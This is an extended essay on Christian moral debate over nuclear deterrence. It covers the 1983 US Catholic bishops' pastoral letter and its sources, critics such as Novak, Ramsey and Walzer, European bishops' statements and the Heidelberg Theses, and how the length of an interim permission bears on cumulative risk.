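The bishops built on two earlier statements. In September 1979 Cardinal John Krol, the Archbishop of Philadelphia, testified in support of SALT II before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on behalf of the bishops' conference. He said that it was wrong to use strategic nuclear weapons or to declare an intention to use them. He said Catholics could nevertheless tolerate possession of the weapons as the lesser of two evils, as long as negotiations were leading toward the end of nuclear deterrence. If that hope disappeared, the church would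 "almost certainly" have to move to "uncompromising condemnation of both use and possession".

Zagano noticed that the second draft quoted this passage without the word "almost", which turned a forecast into a commitment. In the final letter's section on deterrence, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops repeated only Krol's demand for "meaningful and continuing reductions" in nuclear stockpiles. The letter does not say what would follow if that condition failed, though Krol had told the senators what probably would. This omission mattered when 75 U.S. Catholic Bishops returned to the subject fifteen years later.

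The second statement came from John Paul II in June 1982, in a message to the United Nations special session on disarmament. Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, his secretary of state, read it in French on 11 June, five days before Bernardin sent out the first draft. The press gallery was almost empty, according to Crisis Magazine's *The Pope, the Press and Nuclear Deterrence*. *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* (John Paul II, 1982) described deterrence as the modern form of the Roman maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. It quoted Paul VI's warning that each side in a balance of power tries to secure a margin of superiority for fear of being left at a disadvantage, which means that governments trying to match each other can easily end up in an arms race.

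The pope then wrote that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" in current conditions. He accepted it only "as a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament", not as an end in itself. He called it a minimum that should satisfy nobody, because it was always exposed to "the real danger of explosion". He thought that, without a world authority able to keep the peace, negotiation was the only realistic response to the threat of war.

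Krol and the pope both made deterrence conditional on progress toward disarmament. But Krol had called the declared intention to use the weapons wrong and asked Catholics to tolerate the weapons anyway, while the pope called deterrence acceptable and did not discuss intentions. Krol respectfully suggested that "tolerable" would have been more precise, since to tolerate something is to live passively with what is less than satisfactory for the sake of a greater good. In Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, J. Brian Benestad, a theologian at the University of Scranton, argued that the second draft cited the pope in support of a position that was not the pope's, because John Paul II had never said that deterrence was wrong.

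In the final letter, the bishops followed the pope's wording and wrote of "acceptance". They mentioned their own 1976 letter but did not repeat its statement that it is wrong to threaten civilian populations. This changed their task from explaining why a wrong policy could be tolerated to setting the limits within which deterrence was acceptable, and most of the letter's section on deterrence is about those limits.

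### Why the government's assurances were not enough

The bishops wanted to protect both human life, which nuclear war would destroy on an enormous scale, and the freedom and independence of nations, including small ones. They wrote that a balance of forces in which neither side gains superiority could protect both. They did not claim that deterrence had kept the peace since 1945. They noted that some people thought it obviously had, while others replied that the absence of a nuclear war does not prove what prevented it, or blamed deterrence for driving the arms race. John Paul II had told UNESCO in 1980 that nuclear weapons had "probably" prevented a major war, but he wondered whether they always would.

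The bishops then said that no strategy of deterrence may include an intention to kill innocent people. They asked the government whether American strategy included such an intention, since this was partly a question of fact.

Clark answered in a letter to Bernardin on 15 January 1983, which the bishops quoted in an endnote. He wrote that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such", and added that "as such" had no deliberately opaque meaning. He said the United States threatened the Soviet armed forces and the industry that sustained them. He would not promise to leave cities alone, because the Soviet Union might then move much of its war-making capacity into them for protection. Weinberger similarly told Congress that the weapons must never be used deliberately to destroy populations. The bishops accepted that these statements satisfied the rule of discrimination,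 "in principle at least".

But a planner who does not target a population as such may still target the factories, headquarters and airfields located among it. The bishops had learned from published studies that the American war plan identified 40,000 military targets in the Soviet Union, including 60 in Moscow. If, to use invented figures, one warhead hit each Moscow target and killed 30,000 people living nearby, the attack would kill 1.8 million people even though no warhead was aimed at them. Administration officials agreed that a substantial exchange confined to military targets would kill almost as many people as direct attacks on cities. They also told the committee that they hoped to keep any nuclear exchange limited but were prepared to retaliate massively if necessary.

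The bishops then turned from discrimination to proportionality. They wrote that relying only on the immunity of civilians was "an inadequate moral posture", because strikes on industrial or military targets in populated areas could be disproportionate "even though not intentionally indiscriminate". More accurate missiles would not solve the problem. Each warhead might kill fewer bystanders, but governments that thought such weapons safer to use might fire a great many of them. Later in the letter the bishops condemned the "moral casuistry" of anyone who tried to justify killing a million innocent people as unintended because they lived near a military target.

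This reply was stronger than arguing with Clark over the words "as such" would have been, because it applies even if he was telling the truth. But it was also less certain, since the bishops admitted that people could always judge proportionality differently. They still insisted that some cases were clear, and the closest they came to giving a figure was a million deaths.

Counterforce targeting could make the other side fear a first strike. Talk of precise attacks could also encourage people to believe that they could fight a nuclear war within tolerable limits. The choice of targets alone could not make the deterrent acceptable, because the United States would be planning murder if it aimed at cities and might make war more likely if it aimed only at Soviet forces. The bishops therefore had to consider what the deterrent was for and where it was leading.

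### The three criteria

They arrived at what they called "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance of nuclear deterrence", and added that they could not consider deterrence adequate as a long-term basis for peace. They presented this as their own prudential judgment. They judged particular weapons and plans by three criteria:

1. Nuclear deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Governments may not go on to plan for repeated nuclear strikes over a long period, or for "prevailing" in a nuclear war.
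2. Sufficiency is enough. A government that wants only to deter has no reason to seek superiority, and must not.
3. Deterrence should be a step toward progressive disarmament. Each new weapon or change of strategy has to be judged by whether it makes disarmament more likely or less.

The first condition was stricter than NATO's policy, which threatened first use of nuclear weapons against a conventional attack. The bishops wanted NATO to give up that threat quickly, but accepted that it would first need time to build an adequate conventional defence. They therefore allowed NATO a temporary exception to one of the conditions on which they temporarily accepted deterrence.

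The second criterion rules out a race for superiority but does not define how many weapons are sufficient. That depends on how many would survive an attack, and so partly on what the other side builds. A government could add warheads for years and describe each addition as necessary to remain sufficient. The pope had described this drift at the United Nations.

The third concerns whether deterrence is leading towards disarmament, and officials could disagree about that in good faith. Clark's staff, for example, pointed out that Reagan had offered to cancel the Pershing II, an American missile due for deployment in Europe, along with ground-launched cruise missiles, if the Soviet Union destroyed its own intermediate-range missiles. On that view, the planned deployment was a way to obtain disarmament. In their endnotes, however, the bishops report that several experts would class both the Pershing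 II and the MX, a new long-range missile, among the destabilising weapons that the letter opposed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not settle the argument, since nobody can be sure whether Moscow would have signed without the deployment.

The bishops objected to such weapons because they can threaten the other side's missiles and are also vulnerable to attack, which tempts their owner to fire early. They opposed Soviet weapons of the same kind. They also opposed any plans for fighting a nuclear war that went beyond what deterrence required, and any proposal that would blur the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons or make nuclear weapons easier to use.

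They supported:

- an immediate, verifiable agreement between the two superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons systems;
- deep negotiated cuts in both arsenals, especially in destabilising weapons;
- a comprehensive test ban;
- the removal of short-range nuclear weapons, which added more danger than deterrence;
- the removal of nuclear weapons from places that an invading army might overrun early in a war, where commanders would have to decide very quickly whether to use them;
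- stronger controls against accidental or unauthorised launches.

The proposed halt closely resembled the nuclear freeze that activists were then campaigning for. The bishops explained in a note that they had chosen their own wording so that nobody could use it to support or oppose a particular political campaign. The new wording was also broader than that of the second draft, which had covered only new strategic systems.

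The bishops did not ask the United States to disarm alone, but elsewhere in the letter they recommended what they called independent initiatives. One government would take a limited step for a fixed period and invite the other to match it. If no adequate response came, it could reverse the step. Their example was President Kennedy's 1963 announcement that the United States would stop further nuclear tests. A month later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a limited test ban, which became the basis of a treaty. Such a step would have been too small for Grisez, but it gave governments one way to act on the third criterion even when negotiations had stalled.

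Some people had urged the bishops to condemn deterrence entirely because an accident or a deliberate launch could easily escalate into a catastrophe. The bishops answered that such a condemnation would require "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events". That is true, but they had relied on the same kind of judgment to rule out first use. Accepting deterrence also depends on predicting that ending it suddenly would be more dangerous than keeping it for a while.

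### A threat that nobody may carry out

The bishops left very few morally acceptable uses for nuclear weapons. They ruled out striking cities, even after an enemy had destroyed American ones, and they ruled out striking first. They doubted that even a limited reply to a nuclear attack would stay limited, although they did not forbid one.

The letter's coherence depends on that last reservation. A government could plan to answer a nuclear attack only by hitting warships at sea or a remote missile field, and only if it could do so without disproportionate harm. It would intend nothing that the bishops condemned, so its threat could be both honest and permissible. The threat might still deter an enemy, partly through fear that events would get out of control.

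The United States did not have a deterrent like that. Its officials had said that they were prepared to retaliate massively, and had agreed that the number of deaths would be catastrophic. In the summary of their letter, the bishops wrote that a strategy of deterrence must not include an intention to use nuclear weapons in a way that violates discrimination or proportionality. They clearly thought that massive retaliation would violate at least proportionality, so American policy included an intention that their own rule forbade. They never drew this conclusion, and wrote instead that people must scrutinise "with the greatest care" any government's claim to be pursuing a morally acceptable policy of deterrence. Their position makes much more sense as a description of a deterrent that a government might be allowed to keep than as an acceptance of the one that existed in 1983.

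Catholic theologians had been trying to close this gap before the vote, and McCormick reviewed their attempts. John Langan, a Jesuit, argued that because some nuclear attacks could be justified, such as one in a battle between two ships at sea, a government may in principle possess the weapons. He thought that whether it should possess them then depended on weighing the dangers. McCormick agreed that such cases were imaginable but doubted that they could justify the American arsenal, which was not built for them.

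David Hollenbach, another Jesuit, held that no use of nuclear weapons could be justified in the real world. But he defended deterrence by distinguishing the intention to use the weapons from the intention to prevent their use. He thought Krol's toleration was essentially right, but proposed two tests for it: a policy must make war less likely, and it must make arms reductions more likely. The bishops' third criterion closely resembles the second test. McCormick pointed out that someone who chooses a means to a good end still intends the means. Officials who try to prevent war by sincerely threatening retaliation want peace, but they also intend to retaliate if the threat fails.

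Joseph O'Hare, the editor of *America*, complained that Catholics were so preoccupied with pure intentions that they were neglecting the choices actually available. He thought the existing deterrent was the least dangerous of these. McCormick replied that the dangers were of different kinds, since a country that disarms risks suffering a terrible wrong, while a country that keeps its deterrent risks committing one. O'Hare's comparison is not much help to anyone who thinks this difference is decisive, even if he estimated the danger accurately.

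Grisez objected to Krol's idea of toleration, arguing that people tolerate wrongs committed by others and that Krol had turned the word into an excuse for one's own wrongdoing. Bishops command no missiles, so they can perhaps live passively with a policy they dislike, but a Catholic officer on a missile submarine cannot, because the officer is part of the threat. In their letter the bishops asked whether the threat involved only government officials, or also military personnel and the citizens in whose defence it was made. They never answered directly, though they said that no Christian may carry out orders deliberately aimed at killing civilians.

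McCormick had suggested different wording to the conference's staff in July 1982. His version called the possession of nuclear weapons "at best only tolerable", and added, "It may not even be that." His conditions included a firm resolve never to use them. If the conditions failed, and the United States took no unilateral steps toward multilateral disarmament, he said the only acceptable option might soon be to disarm alone. This was more candid than the final letter about what was unresolved. But Langan had already pointed out that a resolve never to use the weapons would make them useless and "needlessly provocative". If Moscow believed in the resolve, the deterrent would lose much of its force, and a secret resolve would be only a bluff.

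Critics to the bishops' right thought the conditions were the mistake. The Catholic writer Michael Novak argued that a deterrent prevents war only if a government is ready to use it, and that staying ready for so good a purpose needed no apology. He also rejected Krol's demand for progress in negotiations. An agreement requires two governments, so Moscow could apparently take away America's moral permission by refusing to negotiate seriously. The independent initiatives in the final letter partly answer this, since Washington could take them alone. Benestad wrote of the second draft that if the bishops thought major elements of American deterrence were immoral, it would be more consistent to call it intolerable. But he also suggested that they had the facts wrong, and that the moral judgment might change if American weapons were not aimed directly at civilians. In the final letter, the bishops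 partly accommodated him by accepting the government's word about its targets, but their argument from proportionality did not depend on that. *A Cautionary Tale*, a later essay from the conservative think tank EPPC, faulted the bishops for treating the weapons as the central threat instead of the regimes that possessed them.

Some Catholics to the bishops' left thought the church should not accept deterrence even conditionally. Commonweal counts among them the monk Thomas Merton, who died in 1968 and had written that no good end could make the risk of nuclear war permissible. Near the end of their discussion, the bishops acknowledged that many in the church held this view, including some bishops. These critics could point out that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament in almost four decades. The bishops did not dispute this, and they respected the critics' reasoning but did not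 adopt their conclusion.

They also conceded that the critics "rightly raise the concern" that some people might use even a conditional acceptance "to reinforce the policy of arms buildup". Their only safeguards against this were the criteria themselves and continued public scrutiny. The concern had some basis. In July 1982, when the committee had described only a "marginally justifiable" deterrent, Clark's staff drafted a reply for Luce in which they called the committee's position "remarkably consistent with current U.S. policy". The one notable exception they saw was the bishops' opposition to using nuclear weapons first.

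## The case that deterrence was a duty of responsible government

The American bishops regarded deterrence as a danger that a government might tolerate for a while. The firmest Christian defenders of deterrence began with the people whom an aggressor would kill or enslave. They argued that a government has a duty to protect those people, and that if only nuclear weapons can do so, the government is obliged to keep the weapons and would be negligent to dismantle them.

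### Novak and the protection of the innocent

Michael Novak, who had objected to the bishops' conditions, wrote the fullest version of this argument. According to Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*, it began in January 1982 with a small group of Catholics who preferred to write their own statement rather than criticise other people's. They sent drafts to more than 200 readers and to Bernardin and the Vatican. Novak published the result in *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age* (1983), a month before the bishops voted.

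He pointed out that a government can use nuclear weapons by exploding them or by intimidating countries that have none. He thought the duty to prevent unjust use covered both, so a policy that made explosions less likely but left whole peoples open to intimidation might not be an improvement.

Novak concluded from Augustine's argument about love of neighbour that failing to defend others can be a sin, and that someone who stands aside while an aggressor injures the innocent is complicit. A private citizen may choose to suffer injustice without resisting, as Christ did, but an official who disarms a country makes that choice for millions of people who have not agreed to it. Grisez wanted American officials to disarm the country anyway, whatever the consequences. He could answer only that officials may not commit murder on anyone's behalf, however many people they are responsible for.

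Novak also thought that unilateral disarmament would bring on the aggression it was meant to prevent. He blamed the pacifism of the 1930s for helping to convince Hitler and the Japanese that the West would not fight. He added that the United States had already tried restraint. In 1968 its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, capped American forces at 1,054 land-based missiles, 600 bombers and 41 missile submarines. By 1982 the Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based missiles. Novak quoted Harold Brown, a later defence secretary: "When we build, they build. When we stop building, they build."

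These figures count missiles, not warheads. From 1970 the United States fitted several warheads to many of its missiles, so Soviet planners were watching a country that was still adding warheads. The episode shows that an American ceiling on launchers did not persuade Moscow to adopt one, but it is weak evidence of how Moscow would have responded to a real freeze.

In Crisis Magazine's *The Morality of Deterrence*, Alan Keyes, then on the State Department's policy planning staff, described how an adversary might intimidate American leaders if it learned that they felt morally bound never to use nuclear weapons. It could make a small demand, then larger ones, until the leaders had to either give in or resist with conventional forces. If they resisted, the adversary could explode a single nuclear weapon to show that resistance was pointless. Keyes concluded that surrender would become the only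 consistent choice, and that the danger would grow as the moral commitment became more convincing. But he admitted that an adversary might always have some doubt about such a commitment, and a government that wrongly relied on it could lose its own cities.

### Whether fear of Moscow justified too much

The case for deterrence depended on the character of the Soviet Union, which Novak called the "linchpin of the dilemma". The United States kept no deterrent against Germany or Japan, though it had fought both. Novak described a Politburo of fourteen men who had reached power by irregular and often murderous means, an ideology that taught that capitalism would inevitably be replaced, and a long Russian history of xenophobia.

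The Catholic writer Christopher Derrick replied in Crisis Magazine's *We Won’t Because We Will* that Moscow could use the same argument to justify its own deterrent. Soviet officials could have pointed to the German invasion of 1941, which cost their country more than twenty million lives. Novak could answer that a free society has a better claim to defend itself than a police state. That is a reasonable answer about who deserves protection, but it does not settle how many people a government may threaten in order to provide it. Novak wrote that liberty is "more precious than life itself". Someone who takes this literally will have trouble calling any number of deaths disproportionate when liberty is at stake.

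### What a deterring government intends

To answer the argument that it is wrong to intend a massacre even conditionally, Novak distinguished several intentions. The fundamental one is never to have to fire. He saw evidence of it in the officers who retire with honour without launching anything, and in the generations of missiles that governments have scrapped unused. A secondary intention, to be ready to fire, is also necessary, because without it the deterrent is "an inert weapon backed up by a public lie". He found a third in the budgets, laboratories and chains of command that a society organises to keep the weapons ready. McMahan had used the chain of command to show that a president's private bluff does not make deterrence innocent. Novak accepted much the same facts and rejected bluffing, but he defended the readiness to fire.

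Novak compared a deterring state to a policeman, who carries a gun to prevent crime, whereas a burglar carries one to threaten people and a murderer carries one to kill them. Novak's policeman threatens only people he might rightly shoot. Derrick thought this left out the closest parallel, a policeman who can prevent a violent crime only by holding a pistol to the head of the criminal's six-year-old son, and who will really shoot the boy if he "has to".

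Derrick's example fits a deterrent aimed at cities better. Novak showed that the people who run a deterrent do not want a war, but they may still be fully prepared to kill children if one comes. Novak's remaining defence was that holding the intention does less harm than allowing a nuclear attack. Kavka had argued for this more carefully and conceded that carrying out the threat would still be wrong.

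### The French and West German bishops

The French Catholic bishops adopted *Winning the Peace* by 93 votes to 2 at Lourdes in November 1983. They rejected unilateral disarmament by the West and declared that "nuclear deterrence is still legitimate", as TIME's *Shared Resolve* reported. They feared Soviet blackmail as well as invasion, since a country that cannot answer a nuclear threat may have to surrender without fighting.

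*After Tension, Detente* (Winters, 1984), a survey of what Europe's bishops had written, printed the main passage in English. The French bishops called deterrence "a logic of distress". They acknowledged that France aimed at cities because a weaker country with few kinds of weapon could not deter a stronger one by threatening only military targets. France's long-range force consisted of five submarines with sixteen missiles each, eighteen land-based missiles and thirty-four bombers. The bishops then quoted the Second Vatican Council's condemnation of destroying whole cities and applied it to their own country's strategy.

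"But threat is not use," they continued, and it was not obvious to them that the threat was immoral just because using the weapons was. A country forced to choose between capitulation and a counter-threat "chooses the lesser evil without claiming to make a virtue of it". This was more candid than Clark's assurances to the American bishops, who had to ask what the targets were.

Winters replied that the threat had to be either sincere or a bluff, and like McMahan he thought a bluff could not stay secret if the whole chain of command shared it. If only the president and the prime minister knew it was a bluff, the church was telling everyone below them that they could prepare for mass destruction with a clear conscience. He concluded that the French formula "preserves either deterrence or morality, but not both". The bishops could have answered that a successful threat kills nobody, so an intention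 may be better than the intended act. But they would have had to reject the older teaching about wrongful intentions, and they did not say they were doing so.

The West German bishops had published *Out of Justice, Peace* that April. Winters found only one paragraph in the 81-page letter on whether anyone may use or threaten to use the weapons. It begins with the strict condition that existing or planned weapons must never make war more feasible or more probable. The bishops saw that this was hard to meet because a threat has to be credible, but a weapon that a government could credibly use in a limited war also makes such a war more feasible. They observed that the risk of a war nobody could limit held both sides back. They called a threat that nobody may ever carry out "a morally intolerable concept", then added that it "is regarded as being particularly effective" in preventing war.

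Winters took this as acceptance of the threat and complained that the bishops had not shown it to be the only means. He thought they might have considered stronger conventional forces, with nuclear weapons kept in reserve but no threat to use them. The bishops' wording is a little more hesitant than he allowed, since they were reporting what others regard as effective. Not every church that feared the Soviet army defended the threat. The Dutch bishops, who also lived within its reach, came close to Winters's alternative in May 1983. They condemned every use of nuclear weapons, accepted that NATO could keep them until both sides agreed to cuts, and gave very cautious approval to strengthening conventional forces.

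### Ramsey and collateral damage

Paul Ramsey looked for a deterrent that would involve no murderous intention at all. He accepted the rule of discrimination without exceptions. But Stewart, in *Christian Soldiers in the Nuclear Age*, a research paper by an American diplomat, explains that Ramsey thought a nuclear war could still be just if both sides struck only military targets. Ramsey developed a theory of deterrence from this in the 1960s:

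1. A government plans to strike only military forces, which it may rightly attack.
2. Even those strikes would kill a great many people living nearby. The government foresees their deaths but does not aim at them.
3. The enemy foresees the deaths too, and the prospect of them deters it from attacking.

A government could then make an enemy fear for its people without ever intending to attack them. Ramsey added that no enemy could be certain that a missile able to destroy a city would not be used on one, so the weapons would deter to some extent whatever their owners intended.

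Double effect does not excuse deaths that are the means to a good end, however, and this deterrent would lose much of its force if nobody lived near the targets. The Presbyterian Church in America's *Christian Responsibility in the Nuclear Age* (1987), a study from a conservative Reformed denomination, generally preferred military targets but admitted that the collateral deaths were "an essential component of the effectiveness of the strategy". Ramsey could reply that the government uses only the enemy's fear of these deaths, which itself kills nobody. This is a good answer, but it implies that a government with cleaner weapons has a weaker deterrent, and Ramsey's logic also favoured cleaner weapons, such as the neutron bomb.

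Critics also thought counterforce targeting was unstable, and Novak's own figures illustrate why. Planners believed they needed two warheads to destroy one missile silo. The hundred MX missiles Reagan requested could carry up to 1,000 warheads, enough to target 500 of the 1,398 Soviet land-based missiles, and Novak concluded that they could not disarm the Soviet Union. He did see a first-strike threat in the Soviet Union's 308 largest missiles, which could carry up to 3,080 warheads against 1,052 American silos. To target every Soviet silo, the United States would have needed about 2,800 accurate warheads, and Moscow would then have had the same reason to fear a first strike. A government that means only to retaliate also gains little by hitting silos whose missiles have already been launched. The Presbyterian Church in America's study found no way to remove the danger that the other side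 would mistake such a force for preparation to strike first.

Novak wanted to target both Soviet military forces and Soviet cities, partly so that a president would have some choice besides destroying the cities. But targeting cities brought back the threat to civilians that Ramsey had tried to remove.

Ramsey's approach still has supporters. Heinrichs argues in *Duty to Deter* (2024) that the United States moved closer to just war doctrine as it made its deterrent more credible over the decades. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads make it easier to spare civilians, but those same missiles also threaten an opponent's silos.

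### Lesser evil and supreme emergency

A "lesser evil" can be a lesser harm, which a person can choose without doing wrong, as a matter of ordinary proportionality, or a lesser wrongful act, which is still wrong to choose. Novak mostly used the first meaning. He said the right choice is the one that "occasions the fewest evil consequences", and that no evil is committed if deterrence succeeds. Derrick took him to mean that it is better to sin than to suffer, which Catholic teaching rejects. The French bishops seem to have felt that something wrong remained in the choice, since they refused to call it a virtue.

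Keyes disliked this kind of apology. He thought Christians should accept deterrence as an "imperfect good", because calling it evil and keeping it anyway is hypocritical. A government that thinks deterrence is good can maintain it indefinitely, as it maintains a police force, while one that considers it a lesser evil has to keep looking for something better and weigh deterrence against each new option. Keyes still wanted to replace deterrence eventually, through negotiated reductions or missile defences.

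The National Association of Evangelicals, the main umbrella body for American evangelicals, asked what people would suffer without a deterrent. Its 1986 guidelines, which Stewart quotes, said that totalitarian regimes had probably killed more people inside their own borders in the twentieth century than international wars had. This comparison is a reason to doubt that surrender would be painless. But many of those killings happened while the United States had nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't show how many lives the weapons saved.

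In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a narrower exception, which he called "supreme emergency", borrowing Churchill's phrase. It allows a political community to override the immunity of civilians only if a danger is both imminent and far worse than ordinary defeat, such as the massacre or enslavement of its people. Walzer thought that Britain may have been justified in bombing German cities while it fought almost alone and had no other way to strike at Hitler, but that this justification had ended long before the Allies burned Dresden in 1945. Lesser-evil reasoning can compare any two outcomes, even when little is at stake, whereas Walzer allowed the comparison only in extreme danger. He held that leaders who kill civilians even then are guilty of a wrong.

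The Presbyterian Church in America's study allowed a similar exception for a country facing annihilation by a totalitarian aggressor, though only with "the greatest caution and reserve". It based the exception on the biblical idea that a people stands or falls together, so war can never completely separate soldiers from civilians.

Walzer thought nuclear deterrence immoral by ordinary standards but saw no practical alternative, because the bomb had made supreme emergency permanent. This stretches his exception a long way, since Britain in 1940 could say what would end its emergency, while two nuclear powers may each remain an emergency for the other as long as both stay armed. The exception still limits what deterrence can be used for, because a threat to destroy cities might be excusable to save a nation from annihilation or enslavement, but not to win a dispute over an oilfield.

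### Whether deterrence kept the peace

If deterrence did not prevent a war, its defenders lose the benefit that was supposed to outweigh its dangers. In 1982, as Christianity Today reported, Novak said that deterrence had succeeded for forty years and did not need tampering with. Others could attribute the absence of war to exhaustion after 1945, or to neither superpower wanting the other's territory. Novak also cited the Cuban crisis as a case of nuclear weapons restraining Moscow, but that crisis was itself about nuclear weapons.

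A long period without nuclear war is also compatible with substantial risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2 percent a year, there would still have been a 46 percent chance of avoiding it from 1945 to 1983. By late 2026, 81 years had passed without one. The chance of that would be about 20 percent if the annual risk were a steady 2 percent, and 44 percent if it were 1 percent. The record is therefore evidence against the highest estimates of risk, but it cannot show how much deterrence contributed to safety.

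Novak's best comparison was with poison gas, which the main armies in Europe had during the Second World War but did not use against each other on the battlefield. They were already at war, so fear of retaliation is a more likely explanation for why they didn't use it. But in the First World War, both sides had gas and used it.

Keyes conceded that the only full test of deterrence would be to abandon it and see whether war followed. He thought it safer to reason from what people knew about Soviet behaviour, and he called the bishops' proposed independent initiatives a dangerous experiment. Yet keeping the deterrent was also an experiment. The editors at the magazine America granted that deterrence had achieved "a kind of peace", but argued that nuclear weapons were becoming more likely to be used because stockpiles were growing and more countries were acquiring them.

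### How many weapons the duty required

Critics' complaint that the defenders had set no limit on the arms buildup is not quite fair to Novak. "Superiority is not essential," he wrote. "Sufficiency is." He also wanted NATO to pay for enough conventional forces to stop relying on short-range nuclear weapons. According to a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine in the Watchtower online library, the French bishops opposed stockpiling more weapons than were needed to make an attack unreasonable.

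Novak did not say how many weapons would be sufficient. He judged sufficiency partly by comparison with a Soviet force that was still growing, and he wanted enough weapons for two targeting strategies. Keyes would not rule out superiority, because deterrence depends on what the adversary thinks and some adversaries might respect nothing less. France, meanwhile, considered itself protected by 98 long-range missiles and a few bombers, though it also had NATO allies.

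Like Clark's staff, other defenders argued that building weapons could lead to cuts. *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense* (Bullert, 1989) reports that Joseph Ryan, the Catholic archbishop for the American armed forces, believed the superpowers would never have signed the 1987 missile treaty if they had accepted the freeze that the bishops wanted. But it is hard to see what would be a reason to stop building if both the growth of the Soviet arsenal and the hope of negotiating it away are reasons to build.

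The Catholic campaign group TFP went further in *Why Nuclear Weapons Are Still Needed*, published shortly before New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026. New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The paper argues against extending it because Russia had blocked inspections and the United States could no longer verify the limit of 1,550 warheads. It credits deterrence with preventing large-scale war among nuclear powers, calls the refusal to deter "sinfully and criminally negligent", and defends expanding the American arsenal. It holds that disarmament would have to wait for the world's moral conversion. It also reprints a 1963 essay that ranks losing the faith as "a greater evil than total nuclear destruction".

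The complaint about inspections is serious, since a government cannot rely on a limit it cannot check. But Russian cheating would justify more American warheads only if the existing ones could no longer survive an attack and be used to retaliate, and TFP does not try to show this. It cites Pius XII, who accepted in 1954 that a nation might use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence. One of his conditions, which TFP itself lists, was that the destruction must not be so widespread that it escaped human control.

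## How long a temporary permission can last

Christians disagreed mainly about how long nuclear deterrence could continue. Few who accepted it wanted to keep it for ever, and even the churches that condemned it rarely wanted it gone at once. An interim ethic allows something for a limited period while people look for a way to end it, so anyone who relies on one must eventually decide whether they are still looking and how much longer they may take. The Methodist bishops concluded in 1986 that governments had already had enough time. The American Catholic bishops kept their permission through two reviews, and then some of them withdrew it. The German Protestant church withdrew its permission in 2007 and restored much of it in 2025.

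### "Still" in the Heidelberg Theses

In the 1950s West Germany rearmed and joined NATO, which relied on nuclear weapons. The dispute over this nearly split the country's Protestant churches. Some Protestants held that merely making or owning the bomb denied the whole Christian creed, while others thought a Christian could serve in an army that threatened to use it. Hermann Kunst, the church's bishop for the armed forces, proposed a commission, and a group of theologians, scientists and other scholars met at a Protestant research institute in Heidelberg. According to Reuter's *Zum ethischen Problem nuklearer Abschreckung heute*, one of them, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, wrote the eleven Heidelberg Theses (1959) in a single night, as the only compromise the group could just about accept. The theses had no official standing, but the West German church relied on them throughout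 the Cold War.

In the seventh thesis, the commission asked the church to recognise giving up weapons as a Christian way to act. In the eighth, it asked the church to recognise the attempt to secure "peace in freedom" with nuclear weapons as well. *The Relevance of the Heidelberg Theses today* (Werkner, 2020) translates the eighth thesis as saying that this attempt "still remains a possible mode of conduct for Christians".

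The commission called the two choices complementary, a word Weizsäcker took from quantum physics. An electron behaves like a wave in some experiments and like a particle in others, and physicists need both descriptions. The commission believed that soldiers and objectors needed each other in a similar way. In its view, nuclear weapons protected, "in a very questionable manner", a free country where people could refuse to bear arms without punishment, and the objectors helped keep new decisions possible.

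Reuter thought the comparison with physics misleading because electrons will always behave like waves, whereas the commission expected deterrence to end. The commission put no time limit on its acceptance of giving up weapons, but it called reliance on nuclear weapons only "still" possible.

Günter Howe, another physicist on the commission, took "still" to mean that people had to use the time the bomb gave them to overcome deterrence, and he wrote that every day they relied on the bomb without doing so was dangerously wasted. Taken strictly, this means that a government has to be working to end deterrence, and that a Christian may serve in its forces only with the aim of making that service unnecessary. But some Protestants saw nuclear weapons as an expression of human sin, which will last as long as humanity does. Reuter pointed out that "still" would then mean until the Last Judgement.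 The commission had made this looser reading easier by aiming to abolish war altogether, because a permission that lasts until war ends could last a very long time.

Werkner, who defends the theses, reads "still" as a condition as well as a limit in time, so that deterrence is defensible only if governments combine it with arms control and disarmament. On this reading, the permission can lapse without a date set in advance, for example if a government abandons every negotiation. Werkner does not say how much disarmament would be enough, and Catholics had left the same question open. Hoppe (1988), in *Der eschatologische Vorbehalt und das »Noch« der Erlaubtheit bewaffneter Friedenssicherung*, set the theses beside the Second Vatican Council's appeal to use the interlude God had granted and the "still" in John Paul II's message of 1982. They all described the time for deterrence as limited,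 but none specified how long it would last.

The commission also disagreed about what happens if deterrence fails before anyone has found a way to stop relying on it. In the ninth thesis it warned soldiers that whoever says A must reckon with having to say B, meaning that someone who joins a nuclear-armed force may have to fire. Helmut Gollwitzer, a theologian on the commission, dissented. He thought a soldier could take part in deterrence after privately deciding to refuse an order to use the weapons, or even to sabotage that order. In his view the permission covered only the effort to prevent a war, so it ended when that effort failed.

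### What a long wait does to the risk

The length of the permission matters even if the danger stays the same each year. Suppose, as an invented example, that deterrence carries a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5 percent over 5 years and about 33 percent over 40. Someone who would accept a 5 percent chance of war to avoid a Soviet attack may well think 33 percent is far too high.

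A church that reviewed its permission every five years would see the same 5 percent risk each time. It could keep renewing the permission for forty years without ever having decided to accept a cumulative risk of 33 percent. Each renewal might be reasonable by itself, since the years a country has already survived don't add to the risk ahead. But a church that expects to keep renewing should consider the forty-year risk before it first grants the permission.

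The total risk also depends on whether the danger is shrinking. If arms control halved the yearly risk every five years, starting from the same 1 percent, the chance of a war would stay below 10 percent however long deterrence lasted. A long permission can therefore be safer than it looks if governments are making real progress in reducing the danger.

Werkner stresses that a church has to weigh the dangers of ending deterrence as well as those of keeping it. Suppose that disarming today would carry a 10 percent chance of war. If a government waits five years at a risk of 1 percent a year and then disarms, it lowers the total risk only if the danger of disarming has fallen to about 5 percent or less by then. If it spends those years building more missiles, it has taken the extra risk without making disarmament safer. This is a good reason to tie the permission to disarmament, as the churches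 mostly did, and to check whether disarmament is getting easier.

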